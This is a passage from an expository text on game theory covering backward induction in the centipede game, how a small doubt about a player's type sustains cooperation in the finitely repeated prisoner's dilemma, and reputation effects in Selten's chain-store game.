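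Aumann later found a proof for the centipede game that avoids the question. In *On the Centipede Game* (1998), he requires players to be rational only at points they actually reach. Suppose they have common knowledge of this at the start, and consider the latest move they could reach. If it were move 3, where a rational Ann takes, Bob would have passed at move 2 knowing he would get 3 instead of 4. If it were move 2, Ann would have passed at move 1 knowing she would get 1 instead of 2. So the latest move they can reach is move 1, and Ann takes.

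The proof depends on defining rationality so that Bob's choice must be rational given what he knows when he makes it. If the choice only has to be rational given what he knew at the start, both players can pass, as Aumann shows with an example. Aumann admits that he has made mistakes in this area more than once. The proof also works only for centipede games. In other games, common knowledge that players are rational at the points they reach does not guarantee the backward-induction outcome.

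### Two readings of "if"

At a conference in 1998, Aumann stated his theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker then stated a theorem that it does not. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* explains how both could be right. Aumann and Stalnaker agreed that a player is substantively rational if, at every point where she might move, she would be rational if the players were to reach it, but they interpreted "if the players were to reach it" differently.

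Halpern builds a model that allows both readings. For each possible state of the world and each point in the game, the model specifies the nearest state in which the players reach that point. Halpern then checks whether the player who moves there is rational in that state. On Aumann's reading, she still rules out any later behaviour by the others that she had already ruled out, while on Stalnaker's, she can change her mind about what they will do next because she is surprised to have reached that point.

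A game that Brandenburger uses for a related purpose shows why this matters. Ann and Bob move in the same order as before, but now their payoffs are always equal.

| How the game ends | Each player gets |
|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 0 |
| Nobody stops | 3 |

By backward induction, both players keep going and get 3 each. Suppose instead that Ann stops at move 1, although she would keep going if she reached move 3, and Bob knows this. On Aumann's reading, Bob would still expect her at move 2 to keep going at move 3, so he would keep going too, and Ann was wrong to stop. On Stalnaker's reading, reaching move 2 would surprise Bob, and he might then expect Ann to stop at move 3. In that case he would stop at move 2, which gives him 1 instead of the 0 he would expect from keeping going. If Ann knows this, she is right to stop at move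 1 and take 2. Both players are substantively rational in Stalnaker's sense, and this can be common knowledge, yet they miss the outcome that is best for both.

Aumann's reading suits a surprising move that reveals nothing about later moves, such as a slip of the hand, while Stalnaker's suits one that may reveal how the other player thinks. We can't tell from the word "rational" which kind of surprise Bob has seen.

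### Certainty before the first move

Ben-Porath assumes that the players are rational and have common certainty of this at the start of the game. He uses certainty in place of knowledge, meaning a belief with probability 1, which can turn out to be false. After a surprise, players may believe anything that fits the moves so far.

This allows Ann to pass. Suppose Bob is certain at the start that she will take. If she passes, he will decide that she is choosing at random, and he will pass too. Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to be like this or to be someone who would take at move 2. Passing is therefore worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5 to her, more than the 2 she gets by taking. Both players are rational, and the whole chain of certainty can hold at the start. Bob is wrong about what Ann will do, and once she passes, he is no longer certain that she is rational.

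Ben-Porath proved that, when no player gets the same payoff from two endings, this assumption allows exactly the outcomes that remain after two steps. The first step deletes every weakly dominated strategy, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The second repeatedly deletes strategies that are worse than some alternative, possibly a randomized one, whatever the others do. In the three-move coin game, this procedure removes only Ann's strategy of passing twice, so the game can end at any of the three moves. In the hundred-move version, it excludes only the last two endings.

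He also looked for extra assumptions that would restore the standard prediction. One is that the players are commonly certain that nobody gives probability zero to the others' true strategies and beliefs, and commonly certain of which possibilities each player takes seriously. They then follow the path of some Nash equilibrium. In the centipede game, this means that Ann takes at once, but in other games the path may differ from the backward-induction path.

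The other is a small chance of mistakes. If the players are commonly certain that everyone thinks every ending is possible and a slip at any given point is very unlikely, they choose their backward-induction strategies. If Ann passes, Bob concludes that she meant to take and slipped, so he still expects her to take at move 3. Here, a small doubt about whether players will carry out their plans leads to the backward-induction prediction, which certainty alone did not guarantee.

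### Looking for a rational explanation

In *Strong Belief and Forward Induction* (2002), Battigalli and Siniscalchi restrict what players may believe after a surprise without assuming mistakes. A player strongly believes something if she is certain of it at the start and stays certain as long as the moves she has seen are compatible with it. They use this idea to describe players who respond to an unexpected move by attributing as much strategic sophistication to the opponent as the move allows. They show that such players reach the backward-induction outcome in perfect-information games without ties.

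In the coin game, this means Bob can't conclude from Ann's pass that she is choosing at random, because passing is rational if she expects him to pass too and plans to take $4 at move 3. So he takes at move 2. Ann foresees this and takes at move 1. If she did pass, Bob would have to stop believing that she had foreseen his reasoning, but he could still believe she was rational.

This works in general only if Bob can find a rational explanation for Ann's move. Brandenburger illustrates the problem with the game in which the players share every payoff. Suppose the model contains only one type of Ann, who is certain that Bob will stop at move 2. She would be irrational to keep going at move 1, whatever she plans to do at move 3, so if she does keep going, Bob has no reason to prefer one explanation to another. He may expect her to stop at move 3, in which case he stops at move 2, as she predicted.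 If the model also contains a type of Ann who expects Bob to keep going, he can explain her first move as an attempt to reach 3, so he should help her reach it.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi therefore use a model that contains, in a technical sense, every possible type of each player. Real players may not consider so many possibilities. Brandenburger suggests that they can be "trapped by their beliefs" in an outcome that neither wants, even though both are rational.

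### Why the repeated prisoner's dilemma is different

Aumann's theorem doesn't apply directly to the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the players choose at the same time in each round. But, as Kreps and colleagues noted, every Nash equilibrium of that game leads to defection throughout. In the last round in which somebody would cooperate, that player could gain at least 0.5 by defecting instead. She would lose nothing afterwards, because the later rounds were going to bring her 0 anyway and she can guarantee at least that by defecting. So an equilibrium can have no such round. This argument doesn't depend on what a player should think of an opponent who has just done something irrational.

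The centipede game is similar, since Ann takes immediately in every Nash equilibrium. The game with shared payoffs differs because it has a Nash equilibrium in which Ann stops at move 1. In that game, the prediction that the players reach 3 depends on how Bob would interpret an unexpected move.

However, Nash equilibrium requires players to be right about what the others will do, and common certainty of rationality doesn't ensure this in the prisoner's dilemma either. Suppose Ann and Bob play three rounds with the payoffs used earlier. Bob is certain that Ann will always defect, so he defects in round 1. If she cooperates in that round, he will decide that she is playing tit-for-tat. He then expects her to defect in round 2, copying his last move, and to cooperate in round 3 only if he cooperates in round 2. He cooperates in round 2 because he loses 1 by doing so but expects to gain 1.5 in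 round 3. If Ann foresees this, she can give up 1 by cooperating in round 1 and gain 1.5 by defecting in round 2. Both players are rational and can be commonly certain of it at the start, and neither initially assigns any probability to the other being a tit-for-tat player.

Binmore rejects what he takes to be Aumann's view, that there is a discontinuity between perfect common knowledge of rationality and a slight relaxation of it. He points to another Nash equilibrium of the three-move centipede game, in which Ann takes at once but Bob would pass with probability one third. Passing is then worth ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2 to Ann, the same as taking, so passing would be just as rational.

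Under Aumann's assumption, Ann can't pass when there is no doubt about rationality, so a small doubt that leads her to pass changes the prediction abruptly. Under Ben-Porath's assumption, she could already pass without any doubt, so part of the prediction's fragility comes from the assumption itself. The cause is clearer in the repeated prisoner's dilemma for theorists who accept Nash equilibrium, because if a small doubt makes cooperation possible in equilibrium, the doubt must be responsible.

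## How can a tiny chance of an irrational player sustain cooperation?

In experiments on the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, people often cooperate for a good part of the game and earn more than the standard theory predicts. Kreps and colleagues wanted to explain this while still assuming that the players are self-interested and reason correctly. Their solution was to give one player a slight doubt about the other.

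### The game and the doubt

Row and Column play *N* rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. As before, each player gets 0 for mutual defection and 1 for mutual cooperation. When only one defects, the defector gets *a* and the cooperator gets *b*. The examples below keep the earlier values, *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −1, but the result holds whenever *a* > 1, *b* < 0 and *a* + *b* < 2. The last condition means that the players do better by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other.

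Column is certainly the standard type, while Row has a small probability *d* of being a commitment type who can only play tit-for-tat.

Kreps and colleagues study the game's sequential equilibria. In a sequential equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal from every point in the game onward, given beliefs that follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. They prove that if the game is long, every such equilibrium must involve a great deal of cooperation, though they don't work out any of them in full.

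### Why Row imitates tit-for-tat

If Row makes a move that a tit-for-tat player couldn't make, such as defecting just after Column has cooperated, it becomes common knowledge that he is the standard type. Backward induction then applies to the rest of the game, so both players defect until the end and get 0.

Standard Row therefore always defects in the round after Column defects, as a tit-for-tat player would. Cooperating would lower his payoff in that round and reveal his type, so he would gain nothing later. This means he can depart from tit-for-tat only by defecting after Column has cooperated. Whether he wants to do this depends on how much he can expect from her if he cooperates instead.

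Suppose there are *n* rounds left, Column has just cooperated, and she gives probability *q* to Row being a tit-for-tat player. She can test him by cooperating until he defects and then defecting for the rest of the game. If he is a tit-for-tat player, she gets 1 in every remaining round. If he is standard, the worst that can happen is that he exploits her once. The test is therefore worth at least

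$$qn + (1-q)b,$$

which is more than *qn* + *b*. Her equilibrium strategy must be worth at least as much, since she could always choose the test instead. With *q* = 0.1 and a hundred rounds left, the test is worth at least 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1 = 9.1, although Column thinks Row is 90 per cent likely to be standard.

If Column has just defected, Row will defect in the next round whatever his type. Column can still cooperate in that round, which gives her *b*, and then start the test with *n* − 1 rounds left. Her payoff is then at least *q*(*n* − 1) + 2*b*.

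These guarantees to Column also protect Row. If he plays tit-for-tat, his total stays close to hers, because after she exploits him he keeps defecting until she has cooperated against one of his defections. Their totals can therefore differ by at most *a* − *b*, or 2.5 in the example. Kreps and colleagues also show that Column does at least as well if standard Row always plays tit-for-tat as she does in equilibrium. So by imitating tit-for-tat, Row can be sure of an expected payoff of at least

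$$q(n-1) + 2b - (a-b) = q(n-1) + 3b - a.$$

Now compare Row's two choices when Column has just cooperated and *n* rounds remain. Defecting gives him at most *a* in this round and 0 afterwards. Cooperating gives him at least *b* in this round and at least *q*(*n* − 2) + 3*b* − *a* in the *n* − 1 rounds that follow. Cooperating is better if

$$b + q(n-2) + 3b - a > a, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad n > \frac{2a - 4b + 2q}{q}.$$

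As long as this holds, Row plays tit-for-tat for certain. Since Column expects the same moves from both types, she learns nothing from his cooperation, and her *q* stays at its starting value, *d*. Row therefore certainly imitates tit-for-tat until the number of rounds left falls to

$$\frac{2a - 4b + 2d}{d}.$$

With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −1, this is 72 rounds for *d* = 0.1 and 702 for *d* = 0.01. The formula doesn't depend on the length of the game, *N*, so making the game longer adds rounds in which Row certainly imitates tit-for-tat but doesn't lengthen the final stretch in which he might stop.

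Column might still defect in some of the early rounds. If she defects once and then cooperates again, she gets 1.5 and −1 instead of 1 and 1, a total loss of 1.5. She would accept this only if it led to better treatment near the end of the game, and the final stretch is too short to make up for many such losses. So the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit, which again doesn't depend on *N*. For *d* = 0.1 the limit is 236 rounds, so in a game of 10,000 rounds both players cooperate at least 97 per cent of the time.

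For any equilibrium with early defections, Kreps and colleagues construct another without them that both players prefer. If the players avoid equilibria that are worse for both of them than another equilibrium, neither defects while more than 73 rounds remain.

### The final stretch

Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that these limits are far from exact. If Column is certain that Row is a tit-for-tat player, their last result still allows defection in the final ten rounds, although she should defect only in the last. They describe play near the end as "very complex" and leave it unsolved.

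An exact answer is easier to find if Column moves first in each round and Row sees her move before he replies. A tit-for-tat Row then copies her move in the same round. In the last round, a standard Row defects whatever she does, so cooperating gives Column 1 with probability *q* and −1 otherwise. She cooperates only if *q* is at least ½.

Now suppose two rounds remain and *q* is below ½. Standard Row can't be certain to defect when Column cooperates, because a cooperative reply would then convince her that he was a tit-for-tat player, and he would rather give that reply and exploit her in the last round. He can't be certain to cooperate either, because she would then learn nothing from his reply and would defect in the last round, so he might as well have exploited her straight away. He therefore randomizes, so that a cooperative reply raises her belief to exactly ½. By Bayes' rule, the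 total probability of a cooperative reply must then be 2*q*, and cooperating is worth

$$2q \times 1 + (1-2q)\times(-1) = 4q - 1$$

to Column. She does it if *q* is at least ¼. Each additional round halves the belief she needs, so with *n* rounds left she cooperates if *q* is at least 1/2ⁿ.

For *d* = 0.01, both players always cooperate until seven rounds remain. From then on, standard Row sometimes defects, so each cooperative reply makes Column more confident that he is a tit-for-tat player. Her belief rises from 1/100 to 1/64, then to 1/32, and so on up to 1/2. From the second of these seven rounds, she cooperates only one time in three, which is just often enough to make Row willing to randomize. If Row is standard, cooperation therefore usually breaks down within a round or two of the start of the final seven.

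| Doubt *d* | Simultaneous moves: final stretch is at most | Column moves first: final stretch is exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72 rounds | 4 rounds |
| 0.01 | 702 rounds | 7 rounds |
| 0.001 | 7,002 rounds | 10 rounds |
| 0.0001 | 70,002 rounds | 14 rounds |

The games are different, so the last column doesn't show how long the final stretch is when the players move at the same time. But it suggests that a small doubt can matter in much shorter games than the general proof requires. In a hundred-round game with a doubt of one in a thousand, the proof doesn't guarantee any cooperation, but the players cooperate for the first ninety rounds if Column moves first.

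### The order of the limits

A small doubt has little effect if the game is short. Suppose there are three rounds with simultaneous moves, and *d* = 0.001. In equilibrium, Column defects in round 1. If Row cooperates in that round, Column can cooperate in round 2, which gives up 1, in the hope that Row is a tit-for-tat player whom she can exploit for 1.5 in round 3. She gains from this on average only if she is at least two-thirds sure that he is. A standard Row therefore cooperates in round 1 in about one game in 2,000, which is rare enough that seeing Row cooperate makes Column two-thirds sure he is a tit-for-tat player. In more than 99.8 per cent of games, both players defect in all three rounds. The exceptions are even rarer when the doubt is smaller.

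Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, describe the general pattern. For a game of any given length, the equilibrium payoffs approach those from constant defection as the doubt shrinks to zero. But for any given probability of a tit-for-tat player, however small, cooperation prevails if the game is long enough. If *S*(*N*, *d*) is the expected share of rounds in which both players cooperate, then

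$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\,\lim_{d\to 0} S(N,d) = 0, \qquad \lim_{d\to 0}\,\lim_{N\to\infty} S(N,d) = 1.$$

So the discontinuity appears only if we first let the game become long and then let the doubt become small. Neither limit exactly describes an actual game, where the outcome depends on how the players' particular doubt compares with the game's particular length. When Column moves first, a doubt smaller than 1/2ᴺ changes nothing, which for ten rounds means any doubt below one in 1,024. For a hundred rounds, a doubt of one in a million is enough to guarantee eighty rounds of cooperation.

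This also explains why the result is compatible with Monderer and Samet's theorem that equilibrium behaviour can survive if the payoffs are common *p*-belief for *p* close enough to 1. If *d* = 0.001 and Row is in fact standard, it is common 0.999-belief that both players are standard. But Monderer and Samet ask how high *p* must be for a given game, whereas here each extra round raises the confidence required. When Column moves first, she defects from the start only if she is more than 1 − 1/2ᴺ sure that Row is standard. In a longer game she would lose more by being wrong about him, because a tit-for-tat player would have cooperated with her for more rounds.

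The order of the limits also matters when one long-lived player, such as a firm, faces an endless series of customers who each buy once. Here the firm's patience takes the place of the game's length. Dalkıran (2016), in *Order of limits in reputations*, considers games of this kind in which the customers see only imperfect signs of the firm's past actions. For any fixed level of patience, however high, a small enough doubt about the firm keeps equilibrium payoffs close to those without the doubt. Large effects arise only if the firm becomes very patient before the doubt becomes very small.

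Even in that order, the effect can disappear if the customers are slightly wrong about the evidence. In *The fragility of reputation effects*, Vong (2026) considers a firm that chooses between high quality, which leads to a good result 90 per cent of the time, and low quality, which does so 50 per cent of the time. The firm would earn 2 per period if it could bind itself to high quality. If customers have no doubt about its type, a patient firm can earn at most 1.75. If they think there is some chance that it always provides high quality, it can earn almost 2 in every equilibrium.

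Now suppose the customers wrongly believe that a firm committed to high quality would get good results 91 per cent of the time. After a long record of 90 per cent, they will conclude that the firm is probably not committed, and has merely found it profitable to provide high quality so far. The odds of commitment typically take about 7,800 periods to fall by a factor of a hundred, but a sufficiently patient firm cares mostly about what happens after that. Vong proves that its payoff is again at most 1.75, even if the customers' error is much smaller than one percentage point. This mistake can't arise in the repeated prisoner's dilemma of Kreps and colleagues, because Row and Column see each other's moves exactly.

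### When both players know that neither plays tit-for-tat

Cooperation can be sustained even when Column has no doubt that Row is standard. In another example from Kreps and colleagues, she almost certainly knows that he is standard, but he isn't sure that she knows. There are three possible states, and the probabilities here are for illustration.

| State | Row's type | Does Column know his type? | Probability |
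|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tit-for-tat | No | 0.001 |
| 2 | Standard | No | 0.009 |
| 3 | Standard | Yes | 0.99 |

Row knows his own type but can't tell state 2 from state 3. Column can't tell state 1 from state 2, but she recognizes state 3. Suppose the true state is 3. Then both players are standard and both know it, but Row thinks there is about a 0.9 per cent chance that the state is 2, in which case Column would think him 10 per cent likely to be a tit-for-tat player.

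If the game is long, that small chance is enough for Row to imitate tit-for-tat, in the hope that Column is unsure of his type. Column knows his type but acts as if she were unsure, because defecting early would reveal to Row that she knows. It would then be common knowledge that he is standard, and they would both defect for the rest of the game. Both players therefore keep cooperating until near the end, and both earn more as a result.

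Adding a fourth state moves the doubt one level higher. Row can't tell state 2 from state 3 but recognizes states 1 and 4, while Column can't tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4. State 4 is almost certain, and in it Row is standard, Column knows this, and Row knows that she knows. But Column thinks the state might be 3, where Row isn't sure that she knows his type. So Row imitates tit-for-tat even though he knows that Column knows his type, and she cooperates in the hope that he is unsure whether she does.

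Kreps and colleagues point out that one can add levels like this without end. With any number of levels, cooperating until near the end is rational if the game is long enough and it isn't common knowledge that Row is standard. The players' information overlaps in the same way as the message counts in Rubinstein's game. In that game, a doubt many levels up prevented Ann and Bob from coordinating on the action that was better for both, whereas here a similar doubt lets the players cooperate when common knowledge would have prevented it.

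The number of levels isn't the only thing that matters. In the three-state example, it is common 0.99-belief that Row is standard, as in the simpler model with *d* = 0.01. As before, the players can still cooperate this close to common knowledge because the game is long.

### Doubting only the payoffs

No change to a player's known single-round payoffs can turn him into a tit-for-tat player, so Kreps and colleagues also ask whether a more ordinary doubt could sustain cooperation. In their second model, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other enjoys mutual cooperation. For a player who does enjoy it, the payoff *a* from exploiting a cooperator is below 1 rather than above it.

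In one equilibrium, both players cooperate until the last few rounds, whatever their types. If either defects early, the other concludes that the defector has ordinary payoffs, and both defect from then on. Players with ordinary payoffs therefore have a reason to imitate those who enjoy cooperating. If time is continuous instead of divided into rounds, there is even an equilibrium in which they cooperate throughout.

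In this model, cooperation requires each player to be unsure about the other's payoffs. Suppose everybody knows that Row has ordinary payoffs, while Column may or may not enjoy cooperating. Row will defect in the last round, so Column should defect too, because even if she enjoys cooperating, she doesn't enjoy doing it alone. Their moves in the second-last round then can't affect the last one, so the same argument applies there and in every earlier round. The only sequential equilibrium is constant defection. In the tit-for-tat model, by contrast, it was enough for Column to be unsure about Row.

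Even with doubt on both sides, some equilibria have no lasting cooperation, and reasonable restrictions on what players may believe after an unexpected move don't rule them out. To see why, suppose exploiting a cooperator is worth only 0.5 to each player, and both know this. Cooperating is then a best reply only for a player who thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria of a single round, and defecting is risk-dominant. So even two players who would both rather cooperate may fail to do so, because neither expects the other to. Kreps and colleagues say that one might choose the cooperative equilibrium because it is better for both players, but that nothing guarantees it. In the tit-for-tat model, by contrast, cooperation prevails in every sequential equilibrium once the game is long enough.

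*Explaining cooperation in the finitely repeated simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma game* (2016) models cooperation as an "assurance problem". Each player attaches a bonus to mutual cooperation, which may be large, small or negative, and doesn't know the other's bonus. A player who prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator may still defect because she is unsure whether the other shares that preference. Repeated play can reduce this uncertainty, since each player's early moves give the other some evidence of her preferences. Letting one player move first also helps, because the second can see whether the first cooperated before deciding.

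Weinstein and Yildiz get the stronger result from doubts about single-round payoffs alone. They replace the tit-for-tat player with someone who can choose any strategy and adds up his payoffs in the usual way, but doesn't know what those payoffs are. He believes that his moves don't affect his total payoff against an ordinary player, so he chooses his strategy with only certain unusual opponents in mind. Weinstein and Yildiz construct his beliefs about these opponents so that tit-for-tat is his only rationalizable strategy. The unusual opponents can be much rarer than he is, so the total probability of all the unusual types, including him, is barely higher than *d*. The ordinary players then face the same situation as in the original model and have the same equilibrium strategies.

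The construction relies on a player who is unsure of his own payoffs. Weinstein and Yildiz leave open whether it would work if everyone knew their own. The construction also requires some types whose payoffs are very different from those of a prisoner's dilemma, although these types can be very rare. If it is common knowledge that all the payoffs are close to the original ones, the only sequential equilibrium is constant defection, however long the game lasts. In the running example, defecting is better than cooperating by at least 0.5 in every round, so it remains better if every payoff differs from the original by less than 0.25.

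## Which small doubts change the prediction, and which do not?

The effect of a small doubt depends on what the players are unsure about, as well as on how unsure they are. In a long prisoner's dilemma, a one-in-a-thousand chance that a player uses tit-for-tat changes the prediction, but the same chance that a player always cooperates does not. The best reply to constant cooperation is to defect, so nobody gains by pretending to be a player who always cooperates. The chain-store game is a good place to start because theorists can calculate exactly how much a given doubt matters there.

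### The chain-store game

Selten introduced the game in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). A monopolist has shops in many towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to enter the market, and if she does, the monopolist either accepts her or fights her with a price war. Later entrants see what happened to earlier ones. These are the payoffs in each town, where *a* is greater than 1 and *b* lies between 0 and 1:

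| What happens | Entrant gets | Monopolist gets |
|---|---|---|
| She stays out | 0 | *a* |
| She enters and the monopolist accepts | *b* | 0 |
| She enters and the monopolist fights | *b* − 1 | −1 |

In the last town, the monopolist has no later entrants to frighten, so it accepts entry, and the last entrant enters. Fighting in the second-to-last town can't change that, so the monopolist accepts entry there too. By backward induction, the same holds in every earlier town, so every entrant enters and the monopolist never fights.

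Selten called this a paradox because a real monopolist would surely fight early entrants to deter later ones. In *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky (2024) imagines a thousand potential entrants, where the first hundred enter and the monopolist starts a price war each time. By backward induction, entrant 101 should still enter, even though the prediction that the monopolist won't fight has failed a hundred times.

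Kreps and Wilson add a small probability *d* that the monopolist is tough, meaning it would rather fight an entrant than accept her. Let *p* be the current entrant's probability that the monopolist is tough. In the last town only a tough monopolist fights, so entering is worth *b* − *p*, and the entrant enters if *p* is below *b*.

When two towns remain and *p* is below *b*, an ordinary monopolist has to randomize, like Row in the prisoner's dilemma where Column moves first. If it were certain to fight, the last entrant would learn nothing from a price war, and if it were certain not to, she would conclude from a single price war that it was tough. So it fights just often enough that a price war raises her belief that it is tough to exactly *b*, where she is willing to stay out. By Bayes' rule, the total probability of a price war is therefore *p*/*b*. Entering the second-last town is worth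 *b* − *p*/*b*, so the entrant there enters only if *p* is below *b*².

Each earlier town adds another factor of *b*. With *n* entrants left, the next one enters only if

$$p < b^n.$$

With *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.001, the threshold is about 0.00098 when ten entrants remain, so the tenth from last stays out. It is about 0.00195 when nine remain, so the ninth from last enters. If there are a thousand towns, the monopolist therefore keeps the first 991 to itself without a fight. The 992nd entrant has about a 26 per cent chance of facing a price war. If the monopolist accepts her, everyone after her enters too.

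### How fast the final stretch grows

The next table shows how many of the last entrants might enter, for three values of *b*. The last column repeats the limit that Kreps and colleagues proved for the final stretch of the simultaneous-move prisoner's dilemma.

| Doubt *d* | *b* = 0.2 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.9 | Prisoner's dilemma, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 21 | 72 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 6 | 43 | 702 |
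| 0.001 | 4 | 9 | 65 | 7,002 |
| 0.0001 | 5 | 13 | 87 | 70,002 |

Making the doubt ten times smaller adds a few entrants in the chain-store game but multiplies the prisoner's dilemma limit by almost ten. In the chain-store game, the number of entrants grows with the logarithm of 1/*d*, because each price war multiplies the entrants' belief by at least 1/*b*. In the prisoner's dilemma proof, the expected gain is roughly *d* times the number of rounds left, so outweighing a fixed loss takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/*d*. Part of the contrast comes from the method of proof, since the final stretch also grows logarithmically in the version of the prisoner's dilemma where Column moves first.

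Kreps and Wilson's solution is not the only sequential equilibrium. Another exists with two entrants, *b* = 0.5 and a two-thirds chance that the monopolist is tough. In it, the first entrant enters and even a tough monopolist does not fight her, because the second entrant would take fighting as a sign of weakness. Kreps and Wilson exclude such equilibria by requiring that fighting never make the monopolist look less tough. Play is then uniquely determined, except at borderline values of *d*.

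### Types worth imitating

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, solve a similar game in which entrants are unsure about the monopolist's behaviour instead of its payoffs. There is a small probability that the monopolist follows a fixed rule of fighting every entrant, and another small probability that it follows a fixed rule of accepting every entrant. Entrants might suspect a fixed rule, for example, because the monopolist is playing a larger game elsewhere or because a firm run by many people needn't act like a single rational player.

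The possibility that a monopolist always fights deters entry, as in Kreps and Wilson's model. If entrants instead think it might always accept entry, this only encourages one of them to test it early. An ordinary monopolist gains nothing if entrants think it always gives way.

Tit-for-tat passes the same test in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who seems to follow it gets cooperation in return. Always defecting fails the test, because the other player defects against anyone who seems to follow that strategy.

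A small doubt also changes the prediction only if an ordinary monopolist cares enough about later towns. If it values a payoff in the next town at a fraction ρ of the same payoff now, deterring everybody for ever is worth at most *a*ρ/(1 − ρ). That is less than the 1 it loses in a price war whenever ρ is below 1/(*a* + 1), which is one third if *a* = 2. Kreps and Wilson point out that such a monopolist accepts the first entrant, however many towns remain.

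Nor do the entrants need to doubt the monopolist's type themselves. Milgrom and Roberts give an example with two entrants and three equally likely states:

| State | Is the monopolist tough? | Does the second entrant know? |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Yes | No |
| *b* | No | No |
| *c* | No | Yes |

The first entrant always knows the state, while the monopolist knows its own type but can't tell *b* from *c*. A price war costs the monopolist 0.2, and keeping an entrant out is worth 1. In state *c*, all three players know that the monopolist is not tough. But the monopolist thinks there is an even chance that the second entrant is unsure of this, in which case a price war now would keep her out later. The expected gain from fighting is 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the monopolist would fight. The first entrant knows this and stays out.

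### Doubt on both sides

A doubt about the rival can cancel the effect of a doubt about the monopolist. Kreps and Wilson also consider a single rival who can enter repeatedly and who may be tough herself, meaning she gains from entering even during a price war. Each side then wants to seem tough, and the two fight until one gives in.

If they can change course at very short intervals, the result depends on how the rival's probability of being tough, *g*, compares with

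$$d^{\,c}, \qquad c = \frac{b}{(1-b)a}.$$

With *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.5, the exponent is one half, so for *d* = 0.01 the critical value is 0.1. When *g* is below 0.1, the total probability that the rival gives in at the start is 1 − *g*/0.1. An ordinary monopolist expects to earn that fraction of what it would earn if nobody ever entered.

| Chance that the rival is tough | Monopolist's share of its full profit |
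|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 99% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.1 or more | 0 |

The doubt about the monopolist is 1 per cent in every row. Whether it protects the monopolist depends on a second doubt, which may also be small.

### A guarantee for a patient player

These solutions all assume a particular list of possible types. Entrants might also suspect other types, such as a monopolist who stops fighting after twenty price wars, and nobody could solve the game for every such list. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, avoid this problem by looking for a bound on payoffs instead of solving for the equilibrium.

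They consider one long-lived player who faces an endless series of opponents, each of whom plays once and cares only about that round. The long-lived player's Stackelberg action is the single action she would most like to commit to publicly, such as fighting in the chain-store game. Suppose the opponents give some positive probability, however small, to a type that always takes this action. If the long-lived player is patient enough, she then gets almost as much in every Nash equilibrium as she would from a public commitment, whatever other types the opponents consider possible.

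The proof, as Wolitzky presents it, needs only Bayes' rule. Let μ be the probability the opponents assign to the type that always takes the Stackelberg action, and let π be the total probability they assign to seeing that action in the current round. If they see it, the probability they assign to this type rises from μ to μ/π.

Now choose a threshold *q* such that opponents respond as the long-lived player wants whenever π is at least *q*. A round in which π is below *q* multiplies μ by more than 1/*q*. But μ is a probability and can't exceed 1. If it starts at μ₀ and the long-lived player always takes the Stackelberg action, the number of such rounds, *K*, must satisfy

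$$\frac{\mu_0}{q^K} \le 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad K \le \frac{\ln \mu_0}{\ln q}.$$

In the chain-store game with *b* = 0.5, an entrant stays out if she thinks a price war is more than 50 per cent likely. With μ₀ = 0.001, the limit is 9.97, so at most nine entrants will enter against a monopolist that always fights. Kreps and Wilson's solution gives the same number, but here the entrants may suspect the monopolist of following any number of other rules.

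At worst, all nine come at the beginning. If the monopolist values each round at δ times the one before, its average payoff is then at least

$$-(1-\delta^9) + \delta^9 a.$$

With *a* = 2, this is 1.74 for δ = 0.99 and 1.97 for δ = 0.999. The monopolist's equilibrium strategy must earn at least this much, since the monopolist could fight every time instead. Reducing the doubt to one in a billion raises the limit from nine entrants to 29, but the monopolist is still sure of 1.91 when δ = 0.999.

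Milgrom and Roberts had found the same kind of limit in their own model. If every entrant could earn elsewhere at least three quarters of what it would earn from unopposed entry, a monopolist that always fights will face at most four entrants when the doubt is about one in a thousand, nine when it is one in a million and 14 when it is one in a billion.

In the infinitely repeated chain-store game, a small doubt removes equilibria rather than adding them. Milgrom and Roberts show that without any doubt the game has many equilibria, including some in which nobody enters and one in which everybody enters and the monopolist earns nothing. When there is doubt, Levine and Fudenberg's result rules out the equilibria that are bad for a patient monopolist.

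However, the result constrains the long-lived player's payoff more than her behaviour. She need not always take the Stackelberg action in equilibrium, because she may have an even better option. Li and Pei (2021) study how far reputation determines what she does. In the entry game, they find that a small subsidy for entrants leads a monopolist that is building a reputation to fight harder, while a large one removes its reason to fight.

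The opponents must also be able to see what the long-lived player would do. Levine and Fudenberg warn that the result needs to be modified when the players don't move at the same time, because opponents may then be unable to tell different strategies apart. For example, a shop that nobody visits can't show that it would have provided good service. The monopolist avoids this problem because it doesn't need to show how it would respond to entry as long as everybody stays out.

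The relationship must also last long enough. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) considers games that an opponent's action can end early, as when a successful attack on a currency brings down the central bank defending it. It points out that the game may then be expected to last fewer rounds than the limit *K*, so the long-lived player may never get the chance to build a reputation.

### When the record is noisy

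*Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992) extends the guarantee to the common case where opponents see only an imperfect sign of what the long-lived player did. If the signs would eventually reveal how she behaves, a patient player can in general expect almost exactly what she would get from the best public commitment, which may be a commitment to randomize.

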